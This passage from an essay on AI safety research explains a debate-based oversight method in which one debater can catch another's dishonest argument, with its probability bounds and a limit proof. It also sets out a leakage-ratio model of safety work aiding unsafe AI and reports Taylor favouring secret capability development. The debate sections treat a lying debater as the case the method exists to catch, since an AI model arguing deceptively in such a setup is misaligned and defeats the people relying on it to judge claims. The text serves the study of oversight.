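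*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 do, a single error could change the result, and Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

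The method also works when each paper's conclusion rests on 99 further claims, and so on. With five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but Bob still has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false one. About 4,700 repeated debates would catch Alice with 99% probability. With this method, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee covers every individual question, while the older method's guarantee holds only on average.

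Li and colleagues also prove that a method can't do fundamentally better than this if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. A better method would have to use some knowledge of how people make their judgements.

Taylor's approach seems to have partly worked for debate. The unlimited version gave researchers a clear target, but adapting it took several new ideas, and the guarantees for limited debaters cover fewer problems. Hobson's vote and indirect normativity may be harder to adapt, because nobody has written F and an ordinary AI may not be able to reason about Christiano's definition.

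Research of this kind might also help people build unsafe AI. Gooen and Shovelain measure this with a leakage ratio, the amount of general AI research a project produces per unit of safety research. Suppose safe AI still needs 2,000 units of safety research, while any powerful AI still needs only 200 units of general research. A project then helps only if its leakage ratio is below 0.1. In their example, a mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 meets this condition, but a rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 does not.

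Taylor expected little leakage while researchers were looking for a design, but a lot once they had one and needed capable AI to put in it. By then, somebody would almost certainly know enough to build an unsafe system. Taylor therefore favoured developing the AI capabilities in secret and using them quickly. One of the authors replied that these would be the most dangerous secrets of all time, and doubted that anyone could keep them for more than about 20 years.

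AIXI theory has probably had little influence on AI development, since it has not been the main driver of recent AI. Debate may have had more. Li and colleagues note that developers have used a similar method to train models in mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.
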